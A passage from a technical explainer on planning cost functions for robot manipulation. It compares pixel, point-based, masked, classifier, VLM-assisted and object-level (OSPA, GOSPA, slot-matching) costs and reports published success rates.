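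The strip calculation extends to this smoother shape. If omitting a bell-shaped event with standard deviation σ adds S to the cost, misplacing it by d adds 2S(1 − e^(−d²/4σ²)). The two errors are equal at a shift of about 1.67σ, or 16.7 grid points for Skok and Pic's event, close to the crossover they observed. A soft-edged event can shift farther than a sharp-edged block before misplacing it is worse than omitting it, but the added cost still levels off at 2S.

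*Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions* (2022) describes how the double penalty discourages a network trained on such a score from predicting rare, localised events at all. A planner does not choose what to predict, but it can choose where objects end up. If it cannot get a block to within half a width of its place, it lowers the cost by hiding the block behind another or moving it outside the frame. In the two-square example, a planner that has already dropped the covering block and must still use a second square would incur a cost of 24 by adding it in plain view and 8 by dropping it out of sight.

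Spreading an object out can also score better than misplacing it. *Why, when a model resolution is improved*, a page by JWGFVR, an international working group on forecast verification, compares two forecasts of a patch of rain. One puts the rain at full strength in the wrong place, and the other spreads the same amount thinly over a larger area, such as four grid boxes. If the real rain fills one box with a strength of 1, the sharp forecast has a squared error of 2. The spread-out forecast has a strength of 0.25 in each of its four boxes, so its error is 0.75 if one of them is the right box and 1.25 if none is. It has a lower error than the sharp forecast even when it misses completely. For this reason, finer weather models, which produce sharper patches, can look less accurate than coarse ones.

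## What other failures does a pixel cost produce, and can they be fixed within the image?

The simulated tower scenes contained only a platform and blocks. A camera filming a robot's table also records the arm, which is often larger than the objects it handles and moves with every action. Because a pixel cost weights things by their area and contrast, the arm can account for most of the cost. Robots planning with a pixel cost have copied the arm's pose from the goal image without moving the object, moved the arm out of the camera's view, and gone to a destination without the object they were meant to bring.

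### Copying the arm's pose

In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert and colleagues looked for alternatives to the pixel cost because the planner often moved the arm to its position in the goal image regardless of where smaller objects ended up. This happened because the arm and its shadows dominated the cost. They do not report how often the planner failed this way.

Suppose the arm covers 300 pixels, a block covers 30, and each of these pixels differs from the table by 1. An arm completely out of place adds 600 to the cost, and a block adds only 60. If pushing the block would leave the arm in the wrong pose at the end of the plan, the planner gets a lower cost by matching the arm's goal pose and leaving the block alone.

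Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, plotted the planning cost during individual movements. Their robot had to place one object in a certain direction from another, and five photographs of finished arrangements specified the task. The pixel cost was the distance to the most similar photograph. During a movement that completed the task, this cost fell much less than the researchers' own cost, although each frame was closer to success than the last. When the planner minimised the pixel cost, it mostly moved the arm towards its pose in a photograph and did not perform the task. A cost based on distance between autoencoder features failed in the same way.

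The plots show only a few movements, but both distances also did substantially worse than the researchers' cost function on 20 tasks with unfamiliar objects. *Visual Foresight* includes the same 20-task comparison, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, tested a pixel cost in many more trials. A simulated arm had six tasks involving a drawer, a tap and two mugs, and the goal image showed the relevant object in its final position. In 300 trials per task, the planner with the pixel cost did about as well as random movements, even though a drawer or mug only had to move 2 cm in the right direction at some point in the trial to count as a success. The planner again tried to match the arm in the goal image.

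The researchers' own cost succeeded in 56% of trials with the same search and learned prediction model, so neither component can explain the pixel cost's poor result. They also tried LPIPS, which measures perceptual similarity by comparing features from a neural network. It did better than the pixel cost but about 30% worse than their own.

### Pulling the arm out of view

Leaving the arm out of the goal image creates a different problem, because the arm then adds to the cost wherever it is visible. In the example above, a visible arm adds 300 and a completely misplaced block adds 60, so hiding the arm lowers the cost five times as much as placing the block correctly.

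*Know Thyself* tested this situation with goal images that showed only the objects. The researchers trained prediction models on videos of a small WidowX200 arm and used them to control two other arms, a simulated Fetch and a real Franka. The standard model predicted the whole image. A "robot-aware" model calculated the arm's movement from its known geometry and learned to predict only the rest of the scene. The researchers tested each model with each of two costs, a pixel cost and a robot-aware cost that compares the arm and the rest of the scene separately. A push succeeded if the object ended within 5 cm of its goal, and a pick-and-place trial succeeded if it ended within 2.5 cm.

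| Prediction model | Cost | Pushing, simulated Fetch | Pick-and-place, simulated Fetch | Pushing, real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixel | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Robot-aware | Pixel | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Standard | Robot-aware | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 30 |
| Robot-aware | Robot-aware | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 22 of 30 |
| Standard, with images redrawn to show the training arm | Pixel | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Not tested |
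| Standard, trained on four robots | Pixel | Not tested | Not tested | 11 of 30 |
| Robot-aware, trained on four robots | Robot-aware | Not tested | Not tested | 27 of 30 |

With the robot-aware model, replacing the pixel cost with the robot-aware cost raised success from 0 to 18 of 20 simulated pushes and from 0 to 22 of 30 real ones. Planners with the pixel cost tended to retract the arm towards its base, where it covered less of the background. Switching to the robot-aware model helped only planners with the robot-aware cost, raising their success on real pushes from 6 to 22 of 30.

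The supplement to *Know Thyself* describes the perfect-model test mentioned earlier, in which the planner succeeded 16% of the time with the pixel cost and 95% with the robot-aware cost. The researchers ran 100 pushing tasks with each cost. In each task, the arm had five actions to push an object to within 1 cm of a goal 10 cm from its starting position. With the pixel cost, the planner moved the arm out of the scene. Removing the arm really did lower the cost, so this was not a prediction error. The cost would be lowest if the arm pushed the object into place and then withdrew, but five actions may have been too few for both. The researchers did not test longer plans.

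The pixel cost can also work. In another test in the supplement, the researchers controlled the original WidowX200 arm, and the standard model with a pixel cost completed 86 of 100 simulated pushes, compared with 92 for the robot-aware model and cost. In pick-and-place, they completed 9 and 11 of 20 attempts, respectively. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers do not explain why the pixel cost did so much better here than in the test with perfect predictions. Among other differences, the WidowX200 trials counted a push as successful within 5 cm instead of 1 cm and allowed ten actions instead of five. The arm's appearance may also have mattered. When a separate network redrew images of the Fetch to look like the WidowX200, a planner with the pixel cost completed 12 of 20 pushes. The harm from a pixel cost therefore seems to depend heavily on the arm and the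 precision the task requires, and the 16% result does not predict how other robots would do.

### Going to the destination without the object

To move an object, a robot must first go to it, which may take the arm away from its position in the goal image. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a pixel cost discourages this detour. The paper's cost adds up the pixel distances between the goal image and every predicted frame, so the planner can lower it by making the scene resemble the goal image as early as possible. The planner therefore sends the arm straight to the destination without picking up the object.

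The researchers tested a real UR5 arm 30 times on each of four tasks. With the pixel cost alone, it turned on a lamp in 60% of trials and grasped a towel in 27%. It never put a banana in a bowl or wiped up water with a towel, both of which require picking up an object and moving it elsewhere.

Intermediate goal images can direct the arm to the object first, but they do not fix the other problems with a pixel cost. The pick-and-place tasks in *Know Thyself* included separate images for picking, lifting and placing, but the Fetch still failed all 20 trials with a pixel cost.

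### Following a few chosen points

A pixel cost gives no guidance when an object does not overlap its goal. Ebert, Dasari and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness via Retrying* that it can also become meaningless when a model predicts blurry images, because the prediction of even a correct outcome then differs from the sharp goal image.

The researchers considered replacing colour differences with distances. Image registration finds where each part of one image appears in another, and the average displacement could serve as a cost. But they expected the arm to still contribute most of the displacement, so the planner would match the arm and ignore small objects. They do not report trials of this cost. If they are right, the planner copies the arm because the cost counts the whole image, and a better way of comparing pixels would not be enough.

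Their solution was to count only points chosen by the user, who clicks on a point on the object and then on its destination. The prediction model produces each new image by moving pixels from earlier ones, so it can also predict where the chosen point will go. Its prediction is a probability distribution Pₜ over possible positions at each future step t. The planning cost is the expected distance to the destination, added up over all T steps of the plan:

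c = Σₜ E[‖dₜ − g‖₂], with dₜ drawn from Pₜ

Here dₜ is the point's position after t steps, g is its destination, and E is the average over the positions in Pₜ. If the point is equally likely to be 4 or 6 pixels from its destination, that step adds 5 to the cost. The cost falls whenever the point is likely to get closer, so it can guide the planner even if the destination is too far to reach within one plan. The rest of the image no longer affects the cost, so copying or hiding the arm doesn't lower it.

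*Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2017) introduced this formula to replace an earlier cost based on the probability that a chosen point would be exactly at its destination when the plan ended. For distant destinations, that probability was close to zero for most plans, so it barely distinguished good plans from bad ones.

The researchers compared the two costs on 20 benchmark pushing tasks, using the same prediction model. With objects from the training data, the new cost reduced the average final distance from 25.9 to 9.2 pixels, while random actions averaged 29.4. With unfamiliar objects, it reduced the distance from 24.6 to 17.5 pixels. A newer prediction model did no better with the same cost, averaging 13.0 pixels for familiar objects and 18.2 for unfamiliar ones. The benchmark did not include a pixel cost over the whole image.

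The newer model also helped because it could keep track of a point while the arm hid it. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert and colleagues had the robot push one object around another that had to stay still. With the newer model, the pushed object ended 10.6 pixels closer to its destination on average, compared with 0.8 pixels with the older model.

The user can choose points with a few clicks and doesn't need a goal image, but must click on every object that matters, including those that should stay still. A single point specifies an object's position but not its orientation, and tasks that involve height require a second camera. All target objects must also remain visible throughout the task, which rules out putting something in a box and closing it.

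### Finding the points again with a goal image

As the robot works, the planner needs the current position of each chosen point. If it relies on its own earlier predictions, it can lose track of the object. *Robustness via Retrying* solves this by using registration only at the chosen points. A network finds each point in the latest camera image by comparing that image with the starting and goal images.

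The starting image usually gives a better match early in the task, and the goal image gives a better one near the end. The planner therefore weights each match by how similar the colours are. If eᵢ is the colour difference for match i, its weight is

λᵢ = (1/eᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/eⱼ)

For example, colour differences of 1 and 4 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weights can still favour the wrong match if two objects in the scene have the same colour.

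On pushes of about 30 cm, the robot succeeded 66% of the time with registration, 45% with a standard object tracker and 20% when it relied on its own predictions. On pushes of about 15 cm, each method succeeded 83% of the time. Registration therefore helps mainly on longer tasks, where the robot has more time to lose track of the object. The user has to provide a goal image and mark the points.

### Masking out the robot

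*Know Thyself* keeps the comparison of pixels but removes the robot from it. The robot-aware cost has one term for the robot and one for the rest of the scene:

C = λ‖r̂ − r_g‖ + ‖ô_w − o_w,g‖

Here r̂ and r_g are the predicted and goal positions of the robot, for instance of its gripper. The predicted image ô_w and the goal image o_w,g exclude the robot's pixels. The designer chooses λ, the weight on the robot's position. For pushing, the researchers set λ to zero, so the planner gained nothing by copying the arm's pose or removing the arm from view. For pick-and-place, they gave the two terms roughly equal influence. When the cost used only the robot's position, the planner ignored the block.

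The mask also lets people demonstrate a task themselves. The researchers recorded five goal images with a human arm in view and marked the arm's pixels by hand. With the same prediction model, the robot reached all five goals using the robot-aware cost and none using the pixel cost.

Creating the robot's mask requires a 3D model of the robot, its joint positions and a calibrated camera. Calibration is easy with access to the robot and camera. For older recordings, the researchers had to mark the gripper by hand in a few dozen images from each viewpoint. A depth camera can correct the mask when an object is in front of the arm.

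Because the cost ignores everything behind the arm, the planner could lower it by hiding a misplaced object behind the gripper. The researchers recognized this possible problem but did not observe it in practice, because their search found the correct solution, which had an even lower cost. A second camera raised the robot-aware system's pick-and-place success from 8 to 14 of 20 trials. With the pixel cost, the robot failed every trial with either one or two cameras.

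Masking the robot does not remove the competition between objects, because the second term still compares all the remaining pixels. A large block that covers several small ones can therefore have the same advantage as before.

### Learning to recognise success

Xie and colleagues trained a network, called a classifier, to estimate the probability that an image shows a completed task, so that the planner does not have to match one particular picture. The planner looks for actions whose predicted images get a high probability. If the task is to put a fork to the right of a plate, the classifier can learn that the fork's position relative to the plate matters but the arm's pose does not.

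For each new task, the user provides five images of success. Five are enough only because the classifier has already learned from many related tasks. For the object-arrangement experiment, the researchers prepared 122 training tasks from 5,490 distinct images, with about 25 successful and 45 unsuccessful examples per task. They placed the arm at random positions in these images so that the classifier would learn to ignore it.

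The classifier also worked better than a pixel cost for training agents by reinforcement learning, in which they learn through trial and error. In a simulated 3D environment, agents found the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials with the classifier and 33.0% with pixel distance. In a task where a simulated gripper arranged a rope of pearls, the median distance from the intended shape was 0.27 with the classifier, 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.16 with a measure based on the rope's true position. The researchers call pixel distance a "reasonably good metric" for this task, which had clean images and a fixed background, but its median error was twice the classifier's.

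A planner can exploit a learned classifier's mistakes. In most of the failed rope trials, the agent scored well without making the right shape. Unfamiliar background objects were the most common cause of failure on the real robot. To reduce false positives, the researchers gave no credit to images with a probability of success below a threshold. This prevents some errors, but it also gives any two plans below the threshold the same score, even if one is much closer to succeeding.

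Nair and colleagues replaced the example images with a written instruction. Their classifier compares the first and latest images and estimates whether the change between them satisfies the instruction. For "open the drawer", the arm's final position no longer matters. The user only has to write a sentence, but the training data took more work, since crowd workers had to write 6,000 descriptions of 3,000 recordings for a real robot. The robot then succeeded in 66% of 50 trials across five tasks. Success fell to 36% without training examples that swapped the first and last images, which help the classifier learn the direction of a change.

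### Using a vision-language model to choose the next target

Chen and colleagues use a vision-language model (VLM), which can interpret images and text together, to prevent the arm from going straight to the destination. The user provides a goal image or a written instruction. The VLM identifies the next object the robot must reach and any obstacles, and another program tracks them through the predicted images. For one obstacle, the VLM-assisted cost is

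C_VLM = Σₜ (‖eₜ − sₜ‖₂ − ‖eₜ − oₜ‖₂)

where eₜ, sₜ and oₜ are the centres of the gripper, the next target and the obstacle in predicted frame t. When the robot has to put a banana in a bowl, the first target is the banana. Once the robot has grasped it, the target becomes the bowl. At each step, the VLM also decides whether to use this cost, the pixel cost or an equal mixture of both.

| Task | Pixel cost only | VLM-assisted cost only | VLM chooses the cost |
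|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on lamp | 60% | 57% | 83% |
| Grasp towel | 27% | 57% | 77% |
| Put banana in bowl | 0% | 47% | 60% |
| Wipe up water | 0% | 10% | 37% |

The VLM-assisted cost did much better than the pixel cost on tasks that required several steps, but combining the two did best on all four tasks. The VLM-assisted cost sometimes failed because the VLM located the wrong target. The formula itself is also flawed, because it gives the same cost at the target and at every point beyond it on a straight line away from the obstacle. If the obstacle is at 0 and the target is at 5, the cost is 0 − 5 = −5 for a gripper at 5 and 3 − 8 = −5 for a gripper at 8. The pixel cost may help the planner distinguish these positions, although the researchers did not test this.

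### What planners use now

The point-based costs, registration and few-shot classifiers described here date from 2017 and 2018. Robot masking and the language-based classifier date from 2021. Most of the 2025 and 2026 planners discussed earlier compare learned features instead of pixels, while some compare slots for individual objects.

Chen and colleagues also developed a version of their system that generates possible three-dimensional paths for the gripper without predicting images. It scores the paths on a map that assigns a low cost to the next target and a high cost to obstacles. With written instructions, this version raised success from 47% to 80% for the banana task and from 23% to 67% for wiping up water, and took less than half as long. Success at turning on the lamp changed little, from 87% to 83%. The researchers warn that without predicted images the system may cope less well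 with unexpected events.

Both versions used GPT-4V, a model from 2023, so their errors in finding targets are weak evidence of what current VLMs can do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, succeeded in all six object-arrangement trials described earlier.

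## How does an object-level cost work, and what does it remove?

Masking the robot stops a planner from copying or hiding its arm, but a pixel-space cost still gives more weight to objects that cover more pixels. An object-level cost avoids this by comparing each object with a single counterpart in the goal image. The planner splits the scene and the goal image into objects, describes each object by a vector, pairs the vectors across the two images and adds up the distances within the pairs.

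The vector can hold readable quantities, such as position and width, or learned numbers, like O2P2's 256 per block. For the two squares and the gap, two numbers per block are enough: the column of its centre and its width. The goal squares are then (2, 4) and (8, 4), and the large block that covers both is (5, 10). The squared distance from the large block to the left square is

(5 − 2)² + (10 − 4)² = 9 + 36 = 45

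and the distance to the right square is the same. A square in its correct place has a distance of 0.

### Scoring only the newest block

O2P2's planner never compares whole scenes. Let R be the set of goal objects it has not yet matched, gᵢ the vector of goal object i, and p(a) the predicted resting state of the block that action a would add. In the planning procedure of Janner and colleagues, the cost of the action is

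C(a) = min ‖gᵢ − p(a)‖₂, taken over all i in R

The planner executes the action with the lowest cost and deletes the goal object that gave the minimum from R.

On an empty platform, the correct left square costs 0 and the large block costs √45, or about 6.7. The greedy planner therefore makes the correct first move, although the pixel cost favoured the large block by 8 to 16. It then deletes (2, 4) from R. Another square in the left position would now cost 6, its distance from (8, 4), so the second square goes to the right. Without the deletion, a square dropped on top of the first one would also cost 0, because the two numbers do not include height.

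The rule takes little compute, but it scores only the newest block. A drop that knocks over an earlier block gets no higher cost than one that leaves it standing, as long as the new block comes to rest in the same place. The planner also deletes the goal object as soon as it has executed the drop, without checking where the block landed. If the model was wrong and the block toppled, the planner does not try that position again.

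### Matching the whole scene

A cost that covers every object has to decide which predicted object belongs to which goal object. If both scenes contain n objects, the optimal one-to-one matching gives

C(P, G) = min over π of Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − p_π(i)‖²

where π assigns a different predicted object to each goal object. Nine blocks allow 362,880 assignments. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for this problem, finds the cheapest one without trying them all.

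Pairing the closest objects first is simpler but can give a higher total. Suppose two squares of the correct width land with their centres at columns 6 and 14, while the goals are at 2 and 8. The closest pair is 6 and 8, with a squared distance of 4. That leaves 14 to be paired with 2, which adds 144, for a total of 148. The optimal matching pairs 6 with 2 and 14 with 8, for a total of 16 + 36 = 52.

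The difference can change the planner's choice. In another possible outcome, one square is exactly right at column 2 and the other is at column 17. Both methods give this scene a cost of 81. A planner that pairs the closest objects first would choose it over the earlier scene, which costs 148 under that method. A planner with optimal matching would choose the earlier scene, because its cost is then only 52.

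Veerapaneni and colleagues give a general form of OP3's cost that uses a looser matching rule, which causes more trouble. It compares each goal object with the closest predicted object, so one predicted object can match several goal objects. If each object is described by its centre and width, a single square in the correct left position has a cost of 0 + 36 = 36, while a single square in the middle of the gap, at column 5, has a cost of only 9 + 9 = 18. A greedy planner would therefore put its first block where the goal image shows empty background.

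This is the averaging problem again, since 5 is the mean of 2 and 8. The large block does badly, at 90, but dividing the scenes into objects is not enough to produce the right first move. OP3's tower planner avoids this mistake with a greedy rule that scores each action only by the closest pair.

### What defeats the covering block

An object-level cost can penalise a wrong shape only if the vectors record shape. In the two-square example, width contributes 36 of the large block's cost of 45. If the vectors contained only the centre, a ten-column block centred on column 2 would cost 0, the same as the correct square.

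Describing each object separately also distinguishes scenes that look identical, such as two touching squares and an eight-column block that matches them pixel for pixel. The two goal squares are described as (2, 4) and (6, 4), and the long block as (4, 8), which is a squared distance of 20 from either square. The masks make this distinction possible by marking a boundary that the picture doesn't show. A system that has to find the objects from the picture alone doesn't have that information.

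In an object-level cost, an object's area no longer affects how much it adds when it is out of place. A 2 × 2 block and a 10 × 10 block each add 9 if they are three columns off. In a pixel cost with a contrast of 1, the small block would add 8 and the large one 60.

The object-level cost also keeps rising with distance. A square 5 columns from its goal adds 25 and a square 50 columns away adds 2,500, whereas the pixel cost is the same for both. The planner can therefore identify which of two distant blocks came closer, as long as distances between the vectors reflect distances in the scene. This always holds when the vectors contain each object's centre and width, but it may not hold when the vectors are learned.

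The designer still has to decide how to weigh different kinds of error. Suppose the description includes a third number for brightness, between 0 and 1. The largest possible brightness error then adds 1 to the cost, the same as placing the square one column away from its target. A planner would therefore accept any brightness error if that brought the square slightly more than one column closer. Multiplying the brightness difference by a larger number makes it count for more relative to position. With learned vectors, the training process sets these weights, and the designer cannot read them directly.

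### Missing and extra objects

A one-to-one matching leaves some objects unmatched when the two scenes contain different numbers of objects, as they do while the planner is building a tower. O2P2 avoids this problem by scoring one block at a time and dropping exactly as many blocks as there are goal objects. A more general cost function has to penalize unmatched objects.

Engineers who track aircraft by radar have the same problem when they judge a tracking program, because the program may miss some aircraft and report others that do not exist. Schuhmacher, Vo and Vo (2008), in *A Consistent Metric for Performance Evaluation of Multi-Object Filters*, proposed a solution called the optimal subpattern assignment metric, or OSPA. For a set X of m objects and a set Y of n objects, with m no larger than n, it is

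OSPA(X, Y) = [ (1/n) · ( min over π of Σᵢ min(c, d(xᵢ, y_π(i)))ᵖ + cᵖ(n − m) ) ]^(1/p)

Here d is the ordinary distance between two objects, and π again assigns each object in X a different partner in Y. The cut-off c is both the largest distance any pair can contribute and the penalty for each unmatched object. The exponent p determines how heavily large errors count. *Optimal Subpattern Assignment Metric for Multiple Tracks (OSPAMT Metric)* (2018) calls the contribution from matched pairs the localisation error and the penalty for unmatched objects the cardinality error.

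Schuhmacher and colleagues work through a case with seven objects in one set and ten in the other. The objects in each of the seven matched pairs are 90 metres apart, and the cut-off is 200 metres. With p = 1, the distance is (7 × 90 + 3 × 200) / 10 = 123 metres. To compute this distance with the Hungarian method, a program can add three dummy objects to the smaller set, each at least 200 metres from every other object, and then match ten with ten.

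The same formula applies to the two-square example. The table uses p = 2 and omits the final square root, which does not affect the ranking.

| Scene | Cost with c = 5 | Cost with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 25 | 100 |
| Large block over both squares | 25 | 72.5 |
| One square, three columns out of place | 17 | 54.5 |
| One square in its correct place | 12.5 | 50 |
| Both squares correct, plus one distant extra block | 8.3 | 33.3 |
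| Both squares correct | 0 | 0 |

The correct square has a lower cost than the large block with either cut-off. With c = 5, the large block is no better than an empty scene, because its distance of 6.7 from either goal exceeds the cut-off. A misplaced block never adds more to the cost than a missing one, since no pair can contribute more than c. This removes the double penalty, so hiding a block that the planner cannot place accurately never lowers the cost.

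However, the cut-off brings back one weakness of the pixel cost. When a block is more than c from its goal, moving it closer does not lower the cost until it comes within c. A larger cut-off lets the cost guide the planner from farther away, but it also penalizes a missing object more heavily relative to a position error.

Schuhmacher and colleagues designed OSPA to replace two metrics that handled differences in the number of objects badly. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any object to its nearest neighbour in the other set. The optimal mass transfer metric spreads one unit of mass evenly over each set and measures the work needed to turn one distribution into the other, so it can split an object's mass among several objects in the other set. In a scenario with several estimates clustered within a metre of each true object, both older metrics gave an error of 1 metre,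 while OSPA, with a cut-off of 200 metres, gave an error of 160 metres.

Both older metrics would also mislead a planner in the two-square example, because they assign a smaller distance to a lone square in the gap than to a lone square in its correct place. The Hausdorff distances are 3 and 6, and the squared mass-transfer distances with p = 2 are 9 and 18. OSPA gives the correctly placed square the lower cost, because it matches a lone square to only one goal and adds the same penalty for the unmatched goal in both scenes.

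### How much should an unmatched object cost?

OSPA divides by the number of objects in the larger set, which can hide progress. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, point out that if there are no true objects, OSPA equals c whether the estimate contains one false object or a hundred. Similarly, if a robot had to clear several blocks from a table, the cost would stay at c until the last block was gone, so a greedy planner would rate removing the first block no better than doing nothing.

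Leaving out the division solves this but creates another odd result. Rahmathullah and colleagues simulated a scene with two true targets and ten false ones, using a cut-off of 8 and p = 1. Without the division, the average OSPA error was 84.5 when the estimate included both true targets, 82.1 when it missed one and 80 when it missed both. The error fell because each missed target could be paired with a false one, for the same penalty the false one would have incurred anyway. A planner with this cost could improve its score on a cluttered table by removing a nearly correct block.

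Their alternative, generalised OSPA (GOSPA), adds cᵖ/2 for each missed or false object and does not divide by the number of objects. In the same simulation, the GOSPA error rose from 44.5 to 46.1 to 48 as the estimate missed more targets.

GOSPA suits radar operators, for whom a missed aircraft and a false report are separate mistakes, but for a planner it brings back the double penalty. With p = 1, a block misplaced by d costs the smaller of d and c, while leaving it out costs c/2, so omission has the lower cost whenever d exceeds c/2. If c equals the block's width, both costs are exactly half the pixel costs of the sliding strip. The designer can raise this threshold by choosing a larger c, whereas in a pixel cost the object's width fixes it.

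*A New Optimal Subpattern Assignment (OSPA) Metric for Multi-target Filtering* (2023) disputes GOSPA's choice. It proposes a metric that sets the cut-off and the penalty for an extra object separately, with the penalty at least as large as the cut-off, and gives an example where GOSPA ranks the intuitively best estimate below another. The disagreement is partly about what the metric is for. If a stray block on the table does harm, the cost function should penalize it as well as the missing block. If the robot still has time to push a misplaced block into position, a cost function that rewards hiding the block is worse than one that treats it as partial progress.

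### Slot-MPC

Slot-MPC, the robot-arm planner from May 2026, compares the predicted scene with the goal using learned slots. It always divides an image into four slots of 128 numbers each, so both have the same number of slots and the cost needs no penalty for unmatched slots. The planner finds the optimal pairing with the Hungarian method and adds up the squared distances between paired slots.

In the block-stacking task, the four slots hold the background, the gripper and the two cubes. The gripper therefore still affects the cost, and the planner may be able to lower the cost by copying the gripper's pose from the goal image. But the gripper fills only one of the four slots, no matter how many pixels the arm covers.

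Spieler and colleagues tested several costs with the same model and search. These included squared distance, cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths), and the squared difference between the slots' masks. In the Stack task, the arm must put one cube on another, and in Square it must fit a square nut over a peg. The other tasks are pressing a button and pulling a lever. The last row shows how the imitation network that proposes the starting actions performs without planning.

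| Method | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, squared distance between slots | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Planning, cosine similarity of slots | 64% | 52% | 44% | 22% |
| Planning, squared difference between masks | 58% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Imitation network alone | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |

All the planners in the table match objects before comparing them, so the drop with masks comes from how the cost describes each object. The researchers report that the mask cost is less biased towards large objects when it uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover.

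IoU measures error relative to the object's size, so the same shift lowers the score of a small object more than that of a large one. Shifting a 2 × 2 square by one column gives an IoU of 2/6, or 0.33, while shifting a 10 × 10 square by one column gives 90/110, or 0.82. But if two masks do not overlap, their IoU is 0 however far apart they are. Spieler and colleagues prefer to compare slots directly, partly because the prediction model is also trained to match slots.

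Each percentage comes from 50 trials, so the differences are uncertain. On Stack, the slot cost succeeded 21 times (95% confidence interval 29% to 56%) and the mask cost 15 times (19% to 44%). On Square, the slot cost succeeded 11 times (13% to 35%) and the mask cost 5 times (4% to 21%). If the trials were independent and the costs equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five on Stack and one in ten on Square. The slot cost did better on all four tasks, which makes a real advantage more likely, but its size is unclear.

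The planner contributes even less. Compared with the imitation network alone, planning with the slot cost added three successes on Stack, two on Square and none on the other tasks. On every task, planning with the mask cost gave fewer successes than not planning. These differences are also within the range of chance, but they are what one would expect if a poor cost made good starting actions worse.

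The search method limits what the experiment can show about the cost. Slot-MPC takes one action sequence from the imitation network and adjusts it in three small steps along the cost's gradient, so its final actions stay close to the proposed ones. The researchers also tried a sampling method that searches more widely, with the imitation network still supplying some candidates. Success fell to 4% on the button and lever tasks and to zero on the other two. They suspect that the wider search reached actions unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. The slot cost may also have misranked outcomes there, and the test does not separate the two explanations.

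### Causal-JEPA

In *Causal-JEPA* (February 2026), Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues tested slots on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped object onto a target. Their system also uses four slots of 128 numbers each. It plans with the cross-entropy method, using the squared distance between the predicted slots and the goal slots as the cost.

The main innovation is that, during training, an object's slot is hidden throughout the recent past except at the earliest moment, which identifies the object. The model has to infer what the hidden object did from the other objects and the robot's actions. Because it can't simply continue the object's previous motion, it has to learn how objects affect one another.

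The comparison began with DINO-WM, a world model that divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. All the systems started from features produced by DINOv2 image encoders.

| System | Scene description | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Patches | 91.3% |
| DINO-WM, modified image encoder | Patches | 88.0% |
| DINO-WM's predictor on slots | Slots | 60.7% |
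| Causal-JEPA without hidden objects in training | Slots | 76.0% |
| Causal-JEPA | Slots | 88.7% |

Switching from patches to slots while keeping DINO-WM's predictor lowered the success rate by about 31 percentage points. Better prediction recovered almost all of the loss, and all three slot systems planned towards the same goal representation. On this task, an object-level cost was not enough on its own, and slots did not achieve a higher success rate than patches.

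Object-level representations made planning much faster. Causal-JEPA's input, including the robot's actions and position readings, contains 768 numbers per time step, about 1% of the 75,264 in DINO-WM's patches. Planning for 50 trials took an average of 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM on the same type of graphics card. Slot-MPC also plans faster, taking about half a second per planning step compared with 145 seconds, although part of that saving comes from its much smaller search.

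DINO-WM, which scored 91% on Push-T, failed every trial on all four tasks in the Slot-MPC experiments. Spieler and colleagues ran complete episodes and gave the planner only images. When they instead set goals 25 steps ahead, as the DINO-WM paper had, the planner reached 56% on Button Press, 10% on Lever Pull, 4% on Square and still 0% on Stack. Removing the robot's position readings also greatly reduced its success. DINO-WM's success depends heavily on the test conditions, so these results don't show that its cost function caused its failures in one study or its lead in the other.

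Push-T is also a poor test of the covering failure because it has only one object to move, so the planner cannot put a larger object in its place. One-to-one matching should help most in scenes with many similar objects, but an encoder also has more chances to divide those scenes wrongly. Nam and colleagues say that the quality of the object encoder limits their system's performance.

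## When does an object-level cost fail, and when is a pixel cost good enough?

An object-level cost compares only the objects that the segmentation finds. If the segmentation is wrong, the planner can aim for the wrong scene even with a perfect model and a thorough search. In the earlier example, the two touching squares had the vectors (2, 4) and (6, 4), which give each square's centre and width. If the segmentation merges the squares because they have the same colour, the goal contains one object, (4, 8). An eight-column block then costs 0 and the correct left square costs 4 + 16 = 20, so the planner makes the same covering mistake as with a pixel cost.

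### Merged, split and hidden objects

Merging by colour also happens with real recordings. When Veerapaneni and colleagues ran OP3 on videos of a robot arm moving cloths and other objects, it first grouped a towel, the arm and the dark edges of a container together, then separated them after the arm had moved for a while. A goal image is still, so it has no movement to help divide the scene. There may not even be one correct division, because what counts as an object depends on the task, as when a stack of plates is one object to someone carrying it but several to someone laying a table.

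An object-level cost can also be wrong when the encoder splits one object into parts. Suppose the encoder divides an eight-column block into halves in the goal image, with (center, width) values of (2, 4) and (6, 4), but into unequal parts in the predicted image, (1, 2) and (5, 6). The sum of squared differences is 5 + 5 = 10, although the block is at its goal position.

Occlusion has a similar effect. If the gripper hides the left half of a correctly placed square, the visible part is measured as (3, 2) instead of (2, 4), which adds 5 to the cost. The planner could lower the cost by moving the gripper away or shifting the square to compensate.

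Objects can also swap slots, because many encoders do not assign them to slots in a fixed order. Without matching, two correctly placed squares in swapped slots would cost 36 + 36 = 72, while two squares in the right slots but each five columns out of place would cost only 50.

### How much does slot quality matter?

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, measured how planning success changes with slot quality. They took versions of the SlotContrast encoder from several stages of its training, from early ones that separated objects poorly to later ones that separated them well. They trained a world model on each version's slots, keeping the model's design and the planner the same.

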